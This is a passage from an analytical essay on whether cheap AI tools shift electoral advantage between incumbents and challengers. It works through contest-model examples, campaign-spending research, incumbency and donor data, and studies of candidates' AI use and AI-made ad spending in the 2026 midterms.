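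Suppose the incumbent has four times the challenger's budget and *r* is 1. The incumbent's chance of winning is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. If AI halves the cost of everything both campaigns do, each does twice as much, and the incumbent's chance is 8 out of 10, which is still 80 percent. The incumbent's chance also stays the same for any other value of *r*, since doubling both efforts multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

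The table gives the richer candidate's chance of winning. Halving both sides' costs would leave every figure in it as it is.

| Ratio of budgets | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59 percent | 67 percent | 74 percent |
| 4 to 1 | 67 percent | 80 percent | 89 percent |
| 10 to 1 | 76 percent | 91 percent | 97 percent |

AI could still change the result by changing *r*, which measures how strongly the ratio of the two budgets affects the odds of winning. More persuasive messages would raise *r*, which helps the richer side, while a flood of texts that nobody reads would lower it. If *r* fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance of winning for a challenger with a quarter of the incumbent's budget would rise from 20 to 33 percent.

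Costs also no longer cancel out when both campaigns save the same amount rather than the same proportion. In the earlier example of a schoolteacher with $300,000 and an incumbent with $3 million, AI cut each side's production costs from $200,000 to $10,000. If only airtime counts as effort and *r* is 1, the teacher's chance of winning rises from about 3 percent to about 9 percent.

The effect of cheaper campaigning also depends on the support candidates have without paying for it. *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending* (Kenkel and Meisels, 2023) uses a version of the contest in which each side starts with some support even if it spends nothing. If this support is worth one unit of effort to each side, and the incumbent buys four more units and the challenger one, the incumbent's chance of winning is 5 out of 7, or 71 percent. If AI then doubles the units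 each side buys, the incumbent's chance rises to 9 out of 12, or 75 percent, so cheaper campaigning helps the incumbent in this example.

In a second example, only the incumbent has free support, which comes from news coverage and years of helping constituents and is worth five units. The incumbent's chance of winning starts at 90 percent and falls to 87 when the amount of campaigning each side buys doubles. In both examples, cheaper campaigning moves the incumbent's chance towards the 80 percent that the budgets alone would produce. This helps a challenger who is held back mainly by the incumbent's fame, but hurts one who is mainly outspent. If the incumbent's official staff also use AI to answer twice as many letters, and the free support doubles too, the incumbent's chance returns to 90 percent.

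### Why challengers seemed to get more for their money

Since 1972, when usable spending figures first became available, researchers have found that challengers for the US House of Representatives get more votes the more they spend, while incumbents get fewer (Jacobson 1990, *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections*). Incumbents spend heavily when they are in trouble, so the campaigning itself presumably doesn't lose them votes. But even after allowing for how much the challenger spent, Jacobson found only a small benefit from incumbents' spending.

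His explanation is that a member of Congress has already saturated the district with information before the campaign starts. Most challengers start out unknown, and voters are reluctant to choose somebody they know nothing about, so challengers have more to gain from advertising. If this is right, cheap AI labour should help challengers more, even when it multiplies both sides' work by the same factor.

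The effect of campaign spending is hard to measure because donors also look at the polls. If an incumbent is caught up in a scandal, the challenger would do well anyway, and donors give the challenger more because they can see this. A researcher who compares this race with a quiet one in a neighbouring district will find that the better-funded challenger got more votes, though the scandal explains both the money and the votes. The incumbent will also have raised more money out of fear of losing, so the same comparison makes the incumbent's spending look useless.

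Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno tried to solve this problem in 1988. They needed a measure of incumbents' spending that did not depend on how threatened the incumbents were that year, so for the 1978 elections they used what the same incumbents had spent in 1976. They reasoned that some politicians simply like raising money and are good at it. With this correction, they estimated that an extra $100,000 added 4.9 percentage points to a challenger's vote share and 4.5 to an incumbent's. Without it, the estimates were 3.3 and 0.2.

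Jacobson replied that an incumbent's spending in 1976 depended on the strength of that year's opponent, and therefore on the kind of district. He also objected that Green and Krasno had assumed an incumbent's last dollar had as much effect as the first. When he allowed for diminishing returns on both sides, challengers got nearly twice as much from their spending as incumbents did. The near-equality between challengers and incumbents held only in 1978. When he applied Green and Krasno's own method to 1986, spending $100,000 in 1978 dollars gained a challenger 2.9 points and an incumbent 0.9.

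His most intuitive objection was that incumbents who spent heavily had still lost. Green and Krasno's figures implied that an incumbent within three points of defeat could win comfortably by spending about $180,000. Yet 42 of the 45 incumbents who lost in 1982, 1984 and 1986 had spent at least that much, and most had spent over $260,000.

Jacobson also had new evidence from a 1986 ABC News and Washington Post survey, which asked voters in September whom they would vote for in their House race and asked again in the last two weeks of the campaign. Among 3,808 voters in 38 districts, 233 moved to the challenger and 186 moved to the incumbent. Challengers who spent less than $204,000 tended to lose ground between the two interviews, while those who spent around $900,000 gained about nine points. The incumbents' spending had no detectable effect.

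That threshold is roughly $600,000 in today's money, twice what the teacher has. The survey is better evidence than final vote totals, because a challenger who was popular from the start would already have been popular in September. But it can't rule out that good candidates both raise more money and finish strongly. Jacobson accepted that statistical models of this kind might never fully separate the effect of money on votes from the effect of expected votes on money. Green and Krasno published a rebuttal in the same issue of the journal.

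### Rematches and mail experiments

The economist Steven Levitt, in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), compared House elections in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once. Suppose a challenger loses to the same incumbent twice, taking 38 percent of the vote after spending $200,000 and 39 percent after spending $400,000. Because the candidates and the district are much the same both times, the one-point difference is a better guide to the effect of the extra money than a comparison with a different race. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect estimated in earlier studies, and that the effect was extremely small whichever candidate spent the money.

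Comparing rematches may miss some of the benefit that Jacobson thought challengers got from becoming known, because voters are already familiar with a challenger who is running for the second time.

Milyo (2013), in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, considers Levitt's study one of the three soundest on congressional races. Milyo, an economist and a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, used the three studies to estimate that an extra $1 million would have been worth between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point in the closest House races of 2012, depending on the study. In his account, most researchers now think that an extra dollar helps a challenger as much as an incumbent who has spent the same amount, but that returns diminish steeply. The challenger's next dollar achieves more only because the challenger has usually spent less.

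Steep diminishing returns to campaigning favour a poorer challenger when both sides gain the same amount of labour. If each doubling of a campaign wins the same number of votes for either side, an extra $100,000 for both candidates helps the poorer one, but a tool that doubles both campaigns helps neither. When both sides gain the same proportion, as they would if AI made every worker twice as productive, the challenger needs another advantage, such as being unknown.

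Field experiments avoid the problem with donors, because the researcher decides who gets the campaign's message. Gerber's *Does campaign spending work?* reports several experiments that he ran with real candidates. J-PAL's *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* describes five tests of campaign mail in Connecticut and New Jersey between 1999 and 2002, which covered 164,220 households.

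Campaign mail from incumbents had no effect on the vote in a New Jersey Assembly race, a Connecticut House race or a general election for Congress. Mail from a mayoral challenger in Connecticut improved the challenger's margin by one vote for every 12 households that received it. Mail helped only one incumbent, in a congressional primary, where it raised the margin by an average of 2.7 percent.

The mayoral result is far above the average for campaign contact in general elections, and it is the only one of the five that involved a challenger. That race was also more competitive than the others. The challenger's mail attacked the incumbent, while the incumbents in the two state legislative races sent positive mail. Any of these differences could explain why the challenger's mail did better.

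Gerber also asked why incumbents would pay for mail that doesn't work. His answer is that they want to be sure of winning and care little about the margin. An incumbent who expects 62 percent of the vote may buy a large campaign in case a scandal or a bad year for the party cuts that to 50. The spending is insurance that makes little difference to the result in most years. Cheap AI would let such an incumbent buy more insurance for the same price, and election results in ordinary years would not show its value.

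The challenger's advantage may also exist only in some countries. David Samuels (2001) found that incumbents and challengers in races for Brazil's Congress got about equal returns from their spending. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) studied a reform that limited spending in Brazilian mayoral elections. Stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to win re-election.

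Jacobson had warned that spending limits would protect incumbents in the United States, because challengers benefit more from extra spending. The Brazilian reform had the opposite effect. Neither case is a direct guide to AI, because a spending limit narrows the ratio between rich and poor campaigns' spending and cheaper tools do not. A limit holds back only the campaigns that would have exceeded it, while cheaper tools let every campaign buy more with the same money.

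### What cheaper campaigning might be worth in votes

Jacobson's estimates for 1978 imply that if AI doubled what both sides' money buys, the challenger would gain about 1.3 percentage points of the vote. In his equation, the challenger's vote share rises by 3.995 times the natural logarithm of the challenger's spending and falls by 2.146 times the logarithm of the incumbent's. Doubling adds 0.693 to each logarithm, so the challenger would gain 2.8 points from the bigger challenger campaign and lose 1.5 to the bigger incumbent campaign.

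Doubling is a generous assumption, because AI doesn't lower the price of postage or airtime. If AI instead frees 20 percent of each budget, work that used to cost $100 costs $80, so the same money buys 1.25 times as much and the logarithm rises by 0.223. The net gain is about 0.4 points. The next table repeats the calculation with Jacobson's estimates for other years, which use a simpler measure of the challenger's political experience.

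| Election | Effect of challenger's spending | Effect of incumbent's spending | Gain if money buys twice as much | Gain if AI frees 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4.346 | 2.109 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 1978 | 3.995 | 2.146 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 1980 | 4.802 | 1.655 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 1984 | 3.787 | 1.489 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 1986 | 2.877 | 1.523 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

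These are illustrations based on old and disputed coefficients, not forecasts. Jacobson published the coefficients partly to show how fragile Green and Krasno's method was. If the two effects are equal, as in the consensus Milyo describes, every gain in the table is zero.

Assuming that both sides save 20 percent is another simplification. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* found that challengers and incumbents differ considerably in what they buy, mostly because of how close their races are. If writing and design make up a larger share of a challenger's budget, AI saves the challenger a larger share. With Jacobson's 1978 figures, a challenger who saves 30 percent against an incumbent who saves 10 percent gains about 1.2 points, three times as much as when both save 20 percent.

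The teacher's race is an extreme case of this. The saving on production nearly triples the teacher's airtime budget, while the incumbent's grows by 7 percent. If each doubling of airtime is worth two points to either side, the teacher makes a net gain of about 2.9 points. If each doubling is worth a tenth of that, which is possible given how widely Milyo's three studies disagree, the net gain is 0.3 points. The teacher could easily need 15 points to win, far more than either estimate.

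Spending may also have little effect until a campaign reaches a certain size. Institute for Free Speech (2009), a group that opposes limits on campaign money, counted more than 5,000 challengers in general elections for the House between 1972 and 2006. About half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won, in 1974. Between 1992 and the time of the count, only three challengers who spent $300,000 or less had unseated an incumbent, two of them in the Republican wave of 1994. If challengers need a minimum amount of campaigning to be competitive, cheap AI lowers the amount of money needed to reach it. But donors also avoid hopeless candidates, so many of these challengers would have lost even with ten times the money.

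### A test from television prices

Differences in the price of television advertising provide something close to a direct test of the effect of cheaper campaigning. A candidate for the House in northern New Jersey has to buy time on New York stations and pay to reach millions of people who live in other districts. A candidate near Dayton, Ohio, doesn't have this problem. In 1994, showing an advertisement once in prime time to 1 percent of the homes in a market cost $1,166 in Los Angeles and $32 in the median market.

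Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder's *Does TV Advertising Explain the Rise of Campaign Spending?* compares House districts in the early 1970s and early 1990s. Television advertising cost about 18 times as much in the most expensive fifth of districts as in the cheapest. Yet candidates in the most expensive fifth spent only 10 percent more in total than those in the cheapest in 1990 and 1992, and only 2 percent more in 1972. Candidates switched to mail where television was expensive. The price of television had no significant effect on incumbents' margins or how often they won.

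This result fits the contest model, which predicts that a change in price alters how much candidates can do but not the balance between them. Both candidates in a district face the same prices. If each candidate chooses how much to spend by weighing the cost against the value of winning, the model also predicts that total spending won't change, which is roughly what happened.

The test has limits. Mail cost about the same everywhere, so the real cost of reaching voters must have varied far less than 18-fold. The cost of television time also rises with the size of the campaign, whereas AI cuts the fixed cost of making an advertisement at least as much as it cuts costs that grow with the campaign. And a finding of no significant effect is compatible with a shift of half a point, about the size of shift that the 20 percent saving produced in most years. The result is strong evidence only against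 the idea that expensive television kept challengers out.

Cheaper campaigning might even reduce competition in some places. In *Higher campaign costs are not necessarily bad for voters*, Prato and Wolton (2016) argue that in constituencies biased towards one party, higher campaign costs make elections more competitive and lead representatives to do more for their constituents. If they are right, lower costs could let politicians in those constituencies do less for voters. Their argument and the television study both cast doubt on the assumption that cheaper campaigns necessarily help outsiders.

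### How much of the incumbents' advantage is left

Cheap AI can make elections more even by reducing the incumbency advantage only if that advantage is still sizeable. Jacobson, in *It's Nothing Personal* (2015), estimated how much better House incumbents did than candidates for open seats, adjusting for how each district voted for president and which party had held the seat. The advantage grew steeply from the 1950s to the 1980s, then shrank to between 3.0 and 3.7 percentage points by 2014.

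The incumbency advantage in US House races had fallen to a record low of 1.1 points by 2024, according to an analysis by the electoral reform group FairVote reported in IVN's *We Already Know Who Will Win 81% of US House Races* (2025). A challenger who eliminated that advantage would gain about as much as in the example where AI doubles what both sides' money buys.

The incumbency advantage shrank because voters became more loyal to their parties. In every presidential election from 1972 to 1992, more than 14 percent of voters backed their own party's presidential candidate but voted for a House incumbent from the other party. In 2012 only 6 percent did. When people vote by party label, an incumbent's reputation for helping constituents wins few votes from the other party's supporters.

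Jacobson points out that incumbents lost this advantage without losing the resources that had supposedly created it. They still had staff, free publicity and publicly funded mail, and their campaign spending had grown by about 10 percent per election, after inflation, for four decades. If so much extra money and labour couldn't preserve the advantage, there is little reason to expect AI labour to rebuild it. A challenger's AI tools can't remove much of it either, because most of it has already gone.

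Estimates of the incumbency advantage depend on what researchers compare. *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, by Myers, Silfa and colleagues, compares a party's vote in the election after it narrowly won a seat with its vote after it narrowly lost one. For Congress, the difference fell from about 11 points up to 2010 to about 4.5 points afterwards. This is larger than FairVote's figure partly because it compares running an incumbent with running against one, which counts the advantage roughly twice. On the same measure, state legislators' advantage fell from 11 points to about 6, and the advantage of statewide officials such as governors and attorneys general disappeared.

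### Which donors still favour incumbents

Myers and colleagues also measured the financial incumbency advantage, using data on more than 86,000 general elections. The data cover Congress from 1980 to 2022 and state offices starting in 2000.

A district that elects Democrats probably also has many Democratic donors, so simply comparing donations in Democratic and Republican districts would be misleading. Myers and colleagues therefore focused on close races, mostly those decided by less than ten points. Whether a candidate wins or loses by 0.2 points is largely luck, so two such districts should be alike except in who holds the seat. If Democrats then receive a much larger share of the money in districts they barely won than in those they barely lost, incumbency is the likely reason.

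The table shows how many percentage points a narrow win added to a party's share of contributions in the next election. A corporate PAC is a committee through which a company or trade group gives limited sums directly to candidates.

| Office and period | All contributions | Individual donors | Corporate PACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, up to 2010 | 24.4 | 13.9 | 49.4 |
| Congress, after 2010 | 15.4 | 2.7 | 64.6 |
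| State legislatures, up to 2010 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 50.4 |
| State legislatures, after 2010 | 17.4 | 6.8 | 51.7 |
| Statewide offices, up to 2010 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 39.0 |
| Statewide offices, after 2010 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 36.0 |

Incumbents' financial advantage fell by about 25 to 50 percent. The figures for statewide offices are uncertain because there were few close races, but the decline is clear in Congress and the state legislatures. All of it came from individual donors. Corporate PACs favoured incumbents as much as before, and in Congress apparently even more. That increase is less certain than the overall stability, because in a second analysis that pooled all offices, corporate support for incumbents stayed flat at about 46 points.

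The incumbents' advantage fell most among small donors, from about 18 points to 3 for people giving less than $200. Among donors who had made at least ten contributions, it fell only from 27 to 23. Myers and colleagues think that partisanship now guides most individual donors, and that convenient online platforms may have encouraged small donors in particular to give along party lines. Companies, by contrast, want access to whoever holds the office, so they have reason to support incumbents of either party.

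This decline happened before campaigns had cheap AI, but it affects who can use AI to raise money. AI is good at drafting appeals to thousands of small donors, and those donors no longer give incumbents much of an advantage. A challenger whose party's supporters are keen to win the seat can now compete for small donations on fairly equal terms. The financial advantage that incumbents still have comes from corporate PACs, which want access to an official. AI can do least about this part of the advantage, because a challenger can't offer access until after winning.

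An incumbent's fundraising can also decide a race before it starts by scaring off the strongest potential opponents. An experienced state senator who sees a large early total can infer that the race will be expensive. Lower entry costs might make such people more willing to run, but they might equally worry that the incumbent's money will now buy more.

### Safe districts, even if campaigning were free

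According to FairVote, being an incumbent was worth only 1.1 points in 2024, yet 372 of the 383 House incumbents who ran for re-election won, or 97 percent. They won so often because most of them represent districts where their party would win with almost any candidate. The winner's margin was at least ten points in 84 percent of House races, including those without a major-party opponent. A shift of 1.3 points from one candidate to the other narrows the margin by 2.6, so it would not have changed the winner in any of those districts.

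Incumbents' results depend heavily on which party their district favours. Jacobson found that between 2004 and 2014 incumbents lost less than 2 percent of the time in districts that leaned towards their own party, 16 percent of the time in evenly balanced districts and 31 percent of the time in districts that leaned towards the challenger's party. Money gave them only limited protection in that last group, where they had outspent the challenger in 88 percent of races, by more than $880,000 on average.

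In the contest model, a safe incumbent can stay safe even if AI makes campaigning free. Suppose a district's partisanship makes the incumbent's effort count 20 times as much as the challenger's, and the incumbent has four times the budget. With *r* at 1, the odds are 80 to 1 in the incumbent's favour, and the challenger has a 1.2 percent chance of winning. If campaigning costs nothing, both sides can do as much as they like, so the difference in budgets stops mattering. The odds fall to 20 to 1, and the challenger's chance almost quadruples, to 4.8 percent.

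Kenkel and Meisels fitted their version of the model to 2,276 House races from 2004 to 2020. Their estimates imply that in a district that would be evenly split without an incumbent, a Democratic incumbent would win 97 percent of the time and a Republican incumbent 92 percent, with spending and voters' ideology held constant. This advantage is too large to come from holding office alone. Incumbents have already won in their districts at least once, so part of it must reflect local support that the measure of ideology misses. The effect of spending was estimated so imprecisely that it could be close to zero or very large.

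Money is also less scarce in close general elections than it used to be. Jacobson wrote in 2015 that nearly every challenger with a plausible chance of winning had adequate funding, because parties and outside groups had become good at finding these races. Spending by outside groups on House races rose from $38 million in 2004 to $261 million in 2012. The challengers who are still short of money, and would save most from cheap AI, are mostly in districts where the result depends on the candidates' party. Challengers in winnable districts already have consultants, pollsters and television advertisements.

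In a safe district, the serious threat to an incumbent usually comes from the primary, where the party label helps neither side. Parties and their allies have less reason to fund a challenger there, so cheap AI may be the only way a candidate with $50,000 can run a professional campaign. But of the races Gerber studied, a congressional primary was the only one in which an incumbent's mail won votes. Incumbents who have seen little point in spending more against the other party may find plenty of use for cheap AI against a primary challenger.

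## Who adopts AI first, and who gains from adopting it

A tool that would help both candidates equally can still change an election if only one of them uses it. Since the 1990s, political scientists have debated who gains from new communication technologies. The equalisation hypothesis predicts that they narrow the gap between political actors, because outsiders can cheaply do what once took a party machine or a television budget. The normalisation hypothesis predicts that the gap will persist, because the actors with the most staff, money and supporters also learn to use the technologies and come to dominate them. Michael Margolis and David Resnick made the best-known case for normalisation in *Politics as Usual* (2000), a book about American politics on the web.

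Evidence about the same technology can support either hypothesis, depending on what researchers count. Suppose 90 obscure candidates and 10 famous ones open social media accounts, and the famous ones get 95 percent of the views. Obscure candidates hold 90 percent of the accounts, but attention is still concentrated on the famous ones. Studies of who uses a technology therefore can't show who benefits from it.

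### Twitter, Facebook and voter data

Twitter helped newcomers raise money. *Social Media and Political Contributions* (Petrova, Sen and Yildirim, 2020) compared donations to candidates for Congress just before and just after they opened an account. Candidates may join Twitter when their campaigns are already gaining support, so a rise in donations alone would not show that Twitter caused it. The study therefore compared regions where many people used Twitter with regions where few did. A good debate performance should raise donations in both, but a Twitter account should raise them more where more people use Twitter. If donations rise by 5 percent in high-use regions and 3 percent in low-use regions, the estimated effect of Twitter is two percentage points.

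This effect was between 1 and 3.1 percent of donations over a campaign for politicians who had never won a seat in Congress, and negligible for experienced politicians. This supports equalisation, but the amounts are small. The schoolteacher with $300,000 would gain between $3,000 and $9,300, against an opponent who has $2.7 million more. The full effect may be somewhat larger, because the method leaves out donations gained through Twitter in regions where few people used it. The estimate is also for one politician joining, and the effect may differ once every opponent has an account too.

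Facebook widened the range of candidates who advertise. Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2020), in *Political Advertising Online and Offline*, compared Facebook's archive of political ads with records of television advertising and found that a much broader set of candidates used Facebook, particularly in races for lower offices. Tech for Campaigns' *2020 Political Digital Advertising Report* found that more than ten times as many state legislative candidates advertised on Facebook as on television. A state house candidate can spend $200 to advertise in a single district on Facebook, instead of paying a television station to reach many other districts as well.

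Facebook advertising made participation more equal, but the evidence doesn't show that the new advertisers won more votes or a larger share of voters' attention. Facebook is also an imperfect guide to AI's effects, because it let small campaigns buy small amounts of exposure, which AI doesn't do.

The use of voter data after 2008 looks more like normalisation. Barack Obama's campaign that year tested 24 versions of its website's email sign-up page. Dan Siroker, who ran the test, later reported that the best version signed up 11.6 percent of visitors, compared with 8.3 percent for the original. About 310,000 people visited the page during the test. A state house candidate whose website gets 3,000 visitors could reliably detect a difference that large only by comparing just two versions, and would probably miss a smaller one. The software for such tests soon became cheap, but attracting visitors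 remained expensive.

Money alone did not ensure that a campaign gained from new technology. Mitt Romney's well-funded 2012 presidential campaign built a system called Orca to track turnout on election day, but it failed that day. Obama's campaign had spent years collecting data and building a team of analysts. Parties later shared voter files and software with candidates for lower offices, which spread some of the benefit. But small campaigns still had fewer staff to act on the data.

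Different uses of AI resemble different earlier technologies. Drafting a leaflet with AI is like opening a Twitter account. It costs almost nothing and helps most where a campaign had nothing before. Testing hundreds of messages is more like Obama's sign-up page, because it works best for a campaign that already has a large audience. A single figure for how many campaigns use AI would combine these two uses.

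### What 12,977 candidates put online

The broadest data on candidates' use of AI come from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, by Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Sarah Tran and Nic Weber at the University of Washington. They compiled a list of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislatures and mayor. They collected text and images from campaign websites and posts on X, along with 2,076 campaign emails from a public archive.

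Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled each of nearly 30,000 text samples as human, AI or mixed, and the researchers counted the last two as AI. By this measure, 7.6 percent of the samples contained AI writing. The share was 8.2 percent for posts on X, 7.5 percent for websites and 3.7 percent for emails.

For images, the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether each one was AI-generated, and it flagged 6.1 percent of about 104,600. This figure is much less reliable. When they tested the model on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-generated, its answers differed from 21.7 percent of the labels. Most of its errors were AI images that it missed, but it also flagged about one in ten of the images labelled as not AI. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1 percent of the campaign images even if no campaign had used AI. It must have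 made this error less often on the campaign images, but these figures don't show how many of the flagged images were AI-generated.

Gueorguieva and colleagues combined the text and image results into one score per campaign, again from 0 to 1, and compared the scores of 6,285 candidates for Congress and state legislatures. In each row below, the other characteristics are held constant.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Relative difference |
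|---|---|---|
| Incumbents compared with challengers | −0.014 | −20 percent |
| Open-seat candidates compared with challengers | −0.005 | −7.4 percent |
| Candidates for Congress compared with state legislative candidates | +0.010 | +16.3 percent |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | +0.003 | +5.3 percent |
| Campaigns with $237,907 compared with campaigns with $19,581 | +0.002 | +3.8 percent |

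The relative differences look large because everyone's scores were low. If 0.014 is 20 percent of the challengers' average, that average was about 0.07. A campaign that published only text would score 0.07 if AI had written 70 of every 1,000 words and people had written the rest. An otherwise similar incumbent's campaign would have 56 AI-written words per 1,000. The campaign with twelve times as much money would have two or three more AI-written words per 1,000 than the poorer one.

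Challengers used AI more than incumbents, as the equalisation hypothesis predicts, while the effect of money weakly supports normalisation. Money probably matters so little because a chatbot subscription costs about as much as a few yard signs, so even a campaign with $19,581 can afford one. Extra money also changed AI use in much the same way for incumbents and challengers, which suggests that differences in funding don't explain why incumbents used less.

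Incumbents may also appear to use less AI for reasons unrelated to how much it helps each side. An incumbent may still be using a website that staff wrote before ChatGPT existed, while a first-time challenger has to write a new one. Incumbents also have more staff to rewrite drafts. Suppose two campaigns each draft ten pages with AI, and the incumbent's press secretary rewrites four of them so thoroughly that the detector classifies them as human-written. The incumbent would appear to use 40 percent less AI, although both used it equally.

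The weakest candidates are largely missing from the comparison. The study covered general elections and kept only the top two candidates in each, so it left out most people who lost a primary. About a third of the candidates it kept had no campaign website or X account that the researchers could find, and some may never have had one. Cheap AI might make the most difference to such candidates. If a state house candidate couldn't afford a website in 2024 and makes one with AI in 2026, a later study would count them as a new user but have no earlier score to compare with.

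Use of AI grew between 2023 and 2025, with the average score rising from 0.055 to 0.076 in state house races and from 0.024 to 0.089 in state senate races. Part of this change may reflect which candidates were running, since 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025.

### What published text can't show

A campaign can use AI heavily without publishing any of its output. It might summarise a county budget, choose which donors to call or poll simulated voters. Campaign spending reports show some of this work. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates in their data who had reported paying for AI tools, mostly for outreach or logistics. Only four had paid for tools that make images, audio or graphics. AI detectors found no AI content from nearly half of the 129.

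Spending reports also miss much of the AI use in campaigns. A candidate who uses a free chatbot has nothing to report, and consultants needn't list their software on invoices. In the survey of political professionals cited earlier, 83 percent used AI every week. That is compatible with AI producing only 7.6 percent of published text samples if professionals use it mainly for research and planning, or edit what it writes.

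Richer campaigns probably have more of this hidden use, because they have more data to analyse and more staff to direct. If so, the small effect of money on AI use in published text understates how much more AI richer campaigns use overall. It could also overstate the difference, because a candidate with no staff may ask a chatbot for advice every evening but write all their own text.

Candidates have little reason to reveal their use of AI. The study found only one campaign website that said it contained AI-generated content. None of the 505 flagged images that the researchers checked by hand carried a disclosure from the candidate or the platform. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey, which the researchers cite, voters who learned that AI had helped with campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. This reaction may deter challengers more than incumbents,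 since voters already have other grounds for judging an incumbent.

### Who paid to show AI-made ads

Advertising data differ sharply from this evidence on who uses AI. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project published its first count of AI-made political ads for the 2026 midterms in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and it updated the count as the election approached.

| Date of count | Ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads |
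|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70 percent |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80 percent |
| 15 October (ads to 11 October) | 220 | $137 million | 81 percent |

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that Republicans accounted for 88 percent of the spending in the October count. After the election, Deck put the total at $187 million and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

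These totals mostly measure spending on airtime. Suppose two candidates each take a day to make a video with the same AI tool. One pays television stations $2 million to show it, and the other posts it on a free account. Only the first video adds to the total. Wealthy campaigns would dominate these totals even if every candidate used AI equally, so we can't use them to decide between the equalisation and normalisation hypotheses.

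The method also favours prominent ads. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for AI visuals in the ads it already tracked. It calls the result an undercount. Its researchers can spot an obvious deepfake, which shows someone doing or saying something they didn't, but will often miss an AI-generated handshake that replaces stock footage. The project's own coders had only just started work when it made the May count, so some of the later growth may reflect a more thorough search. By October, more than 70 percent of the ads it had found carried no disclaimer.

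AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign, even allowing for an undercount. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts total advertising at more than $10 billion by late October. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads is less than 1.4 percent of that.

Republicans' larger budgets explain only part of the party gap in AI-made ads. Between 28 September and 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million supporting Republican Senate candidates and $196 million supporting Democratic ones, a ratio of about 1.36 to one, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). For AI-made ads, the ratio was at least seven to one. If the Senate figures are typical, Republicans spent at least five times as large a share of their advertising money on AI-made ads as Democrats did.

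The gap in everyday writing was far smaller, at least up to 2025, when Republican candidates' scores for AI content were only about 5 percent higher than Democrats'. Republicans therefore seem to have been much more willing to show voters AI video, but not much more willing to let AI write their websites. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters view AI more favourably, partly because Donald Trump and other party leaders have supported it. Both parties have plenty of money, so this difference has more to do with what each expects its supporters to tolerate.

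Comparing challengers with incumbents, and candidates with outside groups, would reveal more about power than comparing the parties does. In the Texas Senate race, for example, outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the advertising in the three weeks after Labor Day, while the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing of his own. Yet Paxton's campaign released one of the year's best-known AI ads, in which a fake James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon. News outlets in the United States and Spain described the ad at no cost to Paxton. A spending count gives an ad like that much less weight than a dull one that a super PAC airs for weeks.

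### AI use by companies and countries

Companies, trade associations and government agencies also try to influence political decisions, and surveys show that large businesses adopted AI faster than small ones. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use any AI technology. In 2024, 41 percent of large businesses did, compared with 11 percent of small ones. In 2025 the figures were 55 and 17 percent. The ratio between the two fell from 3.7 to 3.2, but the gap grew from 30 to 38 percentage points.

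Part of this gap comes from the question, under which a business counts as a user if anyone there uses AI in its work. A bigger business has more people who might. Suppose each employee, at a firm of any size, has an independent 2 percent chance of introducing AI. A firm of 12 would then have a 22 percent chance of counting as a user, and a firm of 250 more than a 99 percent chance.

Campaigns are often smaller than any business in Eurostat's survey, but the US Census Bureau's survey includes the smallest employers. In its early rounds, the largest businesses used AI most, but those with one to four employees used it more than many mid-sized ones. A small business has no legal department to approve new software and no old system to connect it to. The same is true of a candidate who works from home, which may help explain why challengers have been quick to publish AI-written text.

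Differences between countries are larger still. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish businesses used AI, compared with 5 percent of Romanian ones. Danish businesses have more money, better digital records and more staff who can work with those records. If AI strengthens organisations in their dealings with government, Danish interest groups will benefit earlier than Romanian ones. We can't infer from this who gains within either country, because a Danish company that lobbies for a new law will often face Danish opponents with the same tools.

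Surveys like these also give little information about how much an organisation uses AI. A law firm where one partner uses AI to summarise documents counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its work around AI. Large organisations can spread the cost of rebuilding over more cases, as the property company does when it sets up one system to sue 2,000 tenants. The gap between large and small organisations could therefore be wider for heavy use than for any use at all.

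### From using AI to gaining from it

After the midterms, Javaid reported for NPR that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters. The Republicans' losses are consistent with that report, but the losses had many possible causes and would have been much the same if the ads had helped a little.

*Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. This doesn't settle who gains from AI-made ads, because viewers can dislike an attack ad and still remember its accusation, and without AI a small campaign would often have no ad at all.

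Comparing the results of candidates who did and didn't use AI would be misleading. Suppose 100 incumbents each face a challenger and 90 of the incumbents win. Suppose also that AI has no effect on anyone's chances, but challengers are twice as likely to use it. Candidates who used AI would then tend to win less often than those who didn't, which would make AI look harmful to their chances.

| | Used AI | Won | Did not use AI | Won |
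|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Incumbents | 40 | 36 | 60 | 54 |
| All candidates | 120 | 44 | 80 | 56 |

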